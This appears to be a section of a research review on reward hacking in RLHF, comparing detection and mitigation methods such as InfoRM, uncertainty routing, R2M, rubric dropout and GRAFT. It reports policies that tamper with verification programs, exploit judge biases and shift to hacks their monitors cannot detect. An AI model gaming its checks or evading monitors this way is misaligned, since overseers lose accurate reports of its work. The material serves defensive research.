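METR's judgement is about models that existed in July 2026 and Christiano's warning is about the next three years, so the two are compatible. In terms of the four conditions, METR's reassurance depends on models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and their capabilities can grow faster than alignment methods improve. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much fuller access to unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for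 automating AI research.

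## Trials of detection, escalation and other remedies

A model's test scores and written reasoning may both fail to reveal that it has learned to exploit its evaluator, so developers also need safeguards that work during training. Ensemble penalties, the most studied of these, work only when the ensemble's members disagree. Researchers have tested alternatives that try to recognize exploited answers, send uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, change the evaluator as the policy learns, or control which of the policy's parameters are trained on detected hacks.

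### Outliers in the reward model's internal space

A reward model's internal representation of an answer may record features, such as length, that merely happened to accompany good answers in the preference data. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to discard such features. Its objective is

$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

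where *X* is a pair of answers, *Y* is the rater's preference between them, and *S* is the reward model's compressed representation of the pair. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is large when *S* predicts the preference well. The second charges for anything else about the answers that *S* retains, with β setting the price. This design is known as an *information bottleneck*.

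The researchers then trained policies based on four language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled the answers as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. In InfoRM's compressed space, the reward-hacking answers lay far from the answers the policy had given before reinforcement learning, while the trained policy's normal answers stayed close to those earlier answers. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking.

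InfoRM measures how unusual an answer is by its *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

Here *s* represents the answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's answers. The distance is large when an answer differs from the mean in a direction in which the starting answers hardly varied. Suppose each answer is represented by two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the starting answers. An answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 in only the first number is at a distance of 0.5, but one that differs by 0.5 in only the second is at a distance of 5.

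Miao and colleagues use this distance as an alarm and as a penalty. The alarm tracks the share of the policy's answers that lie beyond a threshold distance, which is about 3 in the example. Assuming a normal distribution, 99 per cent of the starting answers should fall within that threshold. In ordinary training this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The penalty subtracts γD from each answer's reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength.

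GPT-4 also compared the trained policies' answers. The table shows how often a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won, tied or lost on prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Opponent trained with | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose (%) | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model and KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
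| Average of an ensemble | 50.9 / 35.5 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 32.3 / 10.5 |
| Ensemble with an uncertainty penalty | 50.3 / 33.8 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 32.7 / 10.8 |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM and KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

Most of the improvement in helpfulness came from the new reward model, InfoRM, and the distance penalty added little. The penalty made more difference to harmlessness, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still got somewhat worse late in training.

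According to Miao and colleagues, the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, because it lowers the reward wherever the starting policy produced few answers. Its formula closely resembles the uncertainty estimate in AdvPO, except that AdvPO measures distance from the reward model's training data. Like other pessimistic penalties, both also discourage good answers that are unusual.

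The distance penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's confidence, so it can penalise an answer that the model confidently misjudges if that answer looks unlike the starting answers. It would probably let through the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's mathematics experiments, because the policies already wrote such solutions before training. The compression may create another blind spot. If raters couldn't tell whether a statement was true, its truth didn't affect their preferences, and InfoRM's objective favours discarding any information about whether it was true.

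Miao and colleagues had no reference reward, and GPT-4 supplied both the comparisons and the hacking labels. Their results therefore don't establish how well InfoRM's alarm tracks a real loss of quality, especially in forms GPT-4 was not told to look for. A reference score kept out of training measures quality more directly, and it can fall even when the answers look typical. It also takes more resources to run and misses errors it shares with the proxy. A developer could use the alarm to choose answers for the reference to check, but would still need to check some that raised no alarm.

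Some exploits may leave little trace in the text of an answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that reward hacking is often implicit when training rewards only the final result. They look for it in gradients, the parameter changes that an example would cause in training.

Others train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that could detect deception researchers had deliberately planted in a model, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers their own training had produced. The likely reason is that planted deception gives the model distinct honest and deceptive modes, which the probe learns to tell apart. Training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing without creating a separate deceptive mode, and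 the probe can't detect the error if the model doesn't internally represent the answer as wrong.

### Asking a stronger judge about unfamiliar pairs

A reward model is fast but often unreliable on new kinds of answers, while a language model that reasons before judging is more reliable but can take many times longer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined the two by using the slower judge only for comparisons where the reward model was uncertain.

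Their reward model compares two answers to a prompt instead of scoring each one separately, because separate scores have no natural zero. The estimated gap in quality between two answers is

$$p=\frac{g}{u},\qquad u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where *g* is the unadjusted gap, φ is a list of features of the pair, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ records how poorly the training data covered each combination of features. For a familiar pair, *u* is close to 1, and it grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. With *g* at 4 and *u* at 1, the model gives the first answer a 98 per cent chance of being preferred. If *u* is 4, the chance falls to 73 per cent.

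The formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If *g* is near zero on a familiar pair, people probably disagree about which answer is better, and a stronger judge may not help. A large *u* means the reward model lacks relevant data. Xu and colleagues therefore send a pair to the judge only when *u* exceeds a fixed threshold. The judge can choose either answer or a tie, and training treats its verdict as highly confident.

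Reinforcement learning can use these comparisons directly. For *K* answers to one prompt, the push on answer *i* is proportional to its average advantage over the others:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j)$$

Four answers to a prompt make six pairs. If 20 per cent of pairs exceed the threshold, training the policy takes an average of 1.2 judge calls per prompt instead of six.

Xu and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers in two public benchmarks into tenths by the reward model's uncertainty and found that its accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. The model was also more uncertain on these benchmarks than on data like its training set. A better judge could improve accuracy substantially. On the hardest part of one benchmark, where misleading style makes the worse answer attractive, a leading reward model chose correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.9 per cent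 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The main comparison was with *random routing*, which sends the same number of pairs to the judge but chooses them at random. Routing by uncertainty produced more accurate preferences and better policies after training.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the reward model is right on 90 per cent of familiar pairs and 55 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of all pairs are unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is 83 per cent. The judge is right on 92 per cent of familiar pairs and 80 per cent of unfamiliar ones, but can be called on only a fifth of all pairs. Random routing raises accuracy to 84.3 per cent, because most calls go to familiar pairs, on which the judge is only slightly better than the reward model. Routing by uncertainty sends the judge the unfamiliar pairs and raises accuracy to 88 per cent, but two thirds of the remaining errors are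 on familiar pairs, which never reach the judge.

This router sends the judge some errors that a gate based on the verdict's probability would miss. If a reward model strongly prefers a bad answer of an unfamiliar kind, its unadjusted verdict looks confident, but *u* is high, so the pair goes to the judge. But like AdvPO's measure, *u* is less likely to catch an answer that exploits a bias in well-covered data, such as a preference for lists.

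Escalation also helps only when the stronger judge is right where the first evaluator is wrong. In Lee and colleagues' audit, the other judges shared nearly all of the first judge's confident misses, so escalating more cases would have corrected few of them. With a fixed threshold, a policy that moves away from familiar answers during training also triggers more judge calls, which can become expensive.

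### Evaluators that change during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every step. Uncertainty routing keeps the reward model fixed while the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing an answer. In the policy's deeper layers, answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, so these states contain some information about answer quality.

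R2M first relies on the reward model's own representation of an answer and gradually gives more weight to the hidden states. After each policy update, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one, with an additional term that spreads the scores further apart. Most of the reward model stays frozen, so the updates take little compute.

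On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over the same reinforcement learning without it. After a correction for answer length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points, so longer answers may account for part of the uncorrected gain. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose by 6.3 points.

The benchmark gains are real, but the new preference pairs contain no outside information about quality. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first is a bad answer that the reward model is confident in. R2M labels it the winner and trains the reward model to prefer it even more strongly to the last. In contrast, when KataGo's developer added examples of successful attacks to its training, the rules of Go determined who had won. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method lowers an upper bound on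 the reward model's misalignment, but the misalignment itself may not fall.

An option that takes fewer resources is to vary which parts of the evaluation count. In *rubric-based* training, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A policy that learns a template satisfying one of them can collect reward for it almost everywhere.

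In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini and served only as the reference.

In the ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference score dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

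A constant bias in either judge could not make the two scores move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the reference judge's errors could have changed as the policy did. A real loss of quality is still the more likely explanation, because the late answers were repetitive.

With rubric dropout, the judge still checks every criterion, but at each step a random part of the rubric doesn't count toward the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600. A criterion is *overcredited* if the training judge accepts it and the reference judge does not.

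| Criteria dropped | Medical reference score | Medical criteria overcredited | Science reference score | Science criteria overcredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The reward on the full rubric hardly changed, so the policies were not simply learning less. At step 600, the largest gains were on criteria that required substantive content. On science questions with half the criteria dropped, the policy met 55.9 per cent of the criteria requiring comparisons, up from 41.9, but its score on criteria requiring examples rose by only about four points. Smaller models also benefited, although the best dropout rate varied.

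The mathematics suggests why a shortcut would suffer more than a broad improvement. If each criterion is dropped with probability *f*, an answer's advantage before rescaling has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

where *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k* and δ_k is how much better the answer does on it than the average answer in the group. Suppose one answer gains a full point on a single criterion, and another gains 0.1 on each of ten. Dropping half the criteria reduces both average advantages to 0.5. But the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.16 for the second, so training receives a much steadier signal in favour of the second. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition and not as an established mechanism.

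Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5 per cent of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, which removes the requirement half the time. It raised the reference score further in both subjects and at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, did worse than no intervention, with an average medical score of 27.0 per cent.

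Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. A developer who could afford the reference judge would have done better to stop the ordinary run at its peak, where the science score was 67.5 per cent, than to use dropout, whose best late average was 57.4 per cent. Dropout is more useful to developers who don't know where the peak is. Each condition had only one run, so small differences between dropout rates may be chance.

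Dropout doesn't depend on the judge's uncertainty, so it can weaken shortcuts that the judge approves with full confidence. It works best when a shortcut satisfies only a few criteria. If confident prose inflates the judge's scores on every criterion, it will still score too high on any random subset of them.

### Confining what the policy learns from a hack

Penalizing the reward hacks that a monitor detects lowers the reward only for those hacks, so undetected ones keep their advantage and training can make them more common. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may therefore fail to detect hacks later.

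Their alternative is called GRAFT. They developed it in the MATS research program with a co-author from Anthropic. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, describe the full method. It adds two sets of new parameters to a frozen model, a *retain adapter* for intended behaviour and a *forget adapter* for hacks. Training then works as follows:

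1. The policy produces answers with both adapters switched on and receives the ordinary reward.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, the update changes both adapters.
3. If the monitor flags it, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. After training, developers remove the forget adapter.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the policy gains nothing by evading it. Doubling the update serves the same purpose, because otherwise the policy would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty. The researchers also train the retain adapter on its own in a separate environment without exploitable flaws, so that the policy still works after the removal.

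In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned each solution with a program to check it. The reward depended on passing this check, so the policy could tamper with the program instead of solving the puzzle. The monitor detected one kind of tampering and missed the rest. With no intervention, the policy came to use the detectable kind in most of its answers. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the policy then cheated undetected about 26 per cent of the time, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought it wasn't cheating.

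With GRAFT, the policy cheated in up to 38 per cent of answers while both adapters were on. Removing the forget adapter cut the rate to 1.6 per cent, below the 4.7 per cent measured before reinforcement learning. The policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer, removing one still left a cheating rate of about 22 per cent, so the method depended on keeping the adapters separate.

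Six toy tasks with a much smaller model gave similar results. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a small undeserved bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The monitor detected three of them. With a penalty, the model learned to use the fourth all the time. With GRAFT, it developed no preference for the undetected word during training, and removing the forget adapter suppressed both the detected and undetected words.

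Ward and colleagues suggest three ways GRAFT could affect undetected hacks. A policy that already earns its reward through a detected hack has less to gain from discovering another. The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks more likely, so that rewarding them changes the retain adapter less, or the forget adapter's existing features for hacking may absorb most of the update. The first explanation fits the puzzle experiment, in which other kinds of tampering never became common, but the evidence for the other two is weak.

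There is some evidence that the forget adapter learned more than one way to cheat. With it switched on, the policy trained on puzzles cheated on 39.6 per cent of a different set of programming tasks, mostly by a method it had not seen in training. The starting model cheated on 11.5 per cent, and removing the adapter lowered the trained policy's rate to 9.9 per cent. But the transfer disappeared in four of five variants with a different task format.

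The researchers also adapted GRAFT to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate recorded work on programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of those were labelled. When explicitly told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT did so on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained only on clean records cheated on about 30 per cent. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers ran each method only once.

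The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple programs with chosen blind spots, and a language-model monitor may behave differently. The researchers also picked tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how common that failure is. If the policy produces only hacks, it never practises the intended task, and some useful skills may end up in the adapter that developers remove. GRAFT also fails if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. A simpler method, *inoculation prompting*, did as well as GRAFT in a version of the puzzle task where half the prompts allowed cheating. It adds an instruction that encourages the unwanted behaviour during training and removes it afterwards.

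### Which errors each method reaches

In the table, reported doubt means that the evaluator or its uncertainty estimate marks a case as uncertain.

| Method | What it responds to | Does it reach reported doubt? | Does it reach confident misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble penalty | Disagreement among reward models | Yes | Not when all members share the error |
| InfoRM with its distance penalty | Distance from the starting policy's answers | Only if the doubtful answers are also unusual | Yes, if they look unlike the starting answers |
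| Uncertainty routing | Pairs unlike the reward model's training data | Yes, if the doubt comes from a lack of data | Only on unfamiliar pairs that the stronger judge gets right |
| R2M | Changes in the policy's hidden states | Not specifically | Not reliably, and it may reinforce them |
| Rubric dropout | Nothing, since the choice of criteria is random | Not specifically | Partly, if they depend on a few criteria |
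| Penalty on detected hacks | The monitor's flags | Yes, if doubtful cases are flagged | No, and it may make them more common |
| GRAFT | The monitor's flags | Yes, if doubtful cases are flagged | Yes, if they are similar enough to detected hacks |
| Reference score kept out of training | A fall in measured quality | Reveals the harm but does not correct it | Reveals those that the reference does not share |
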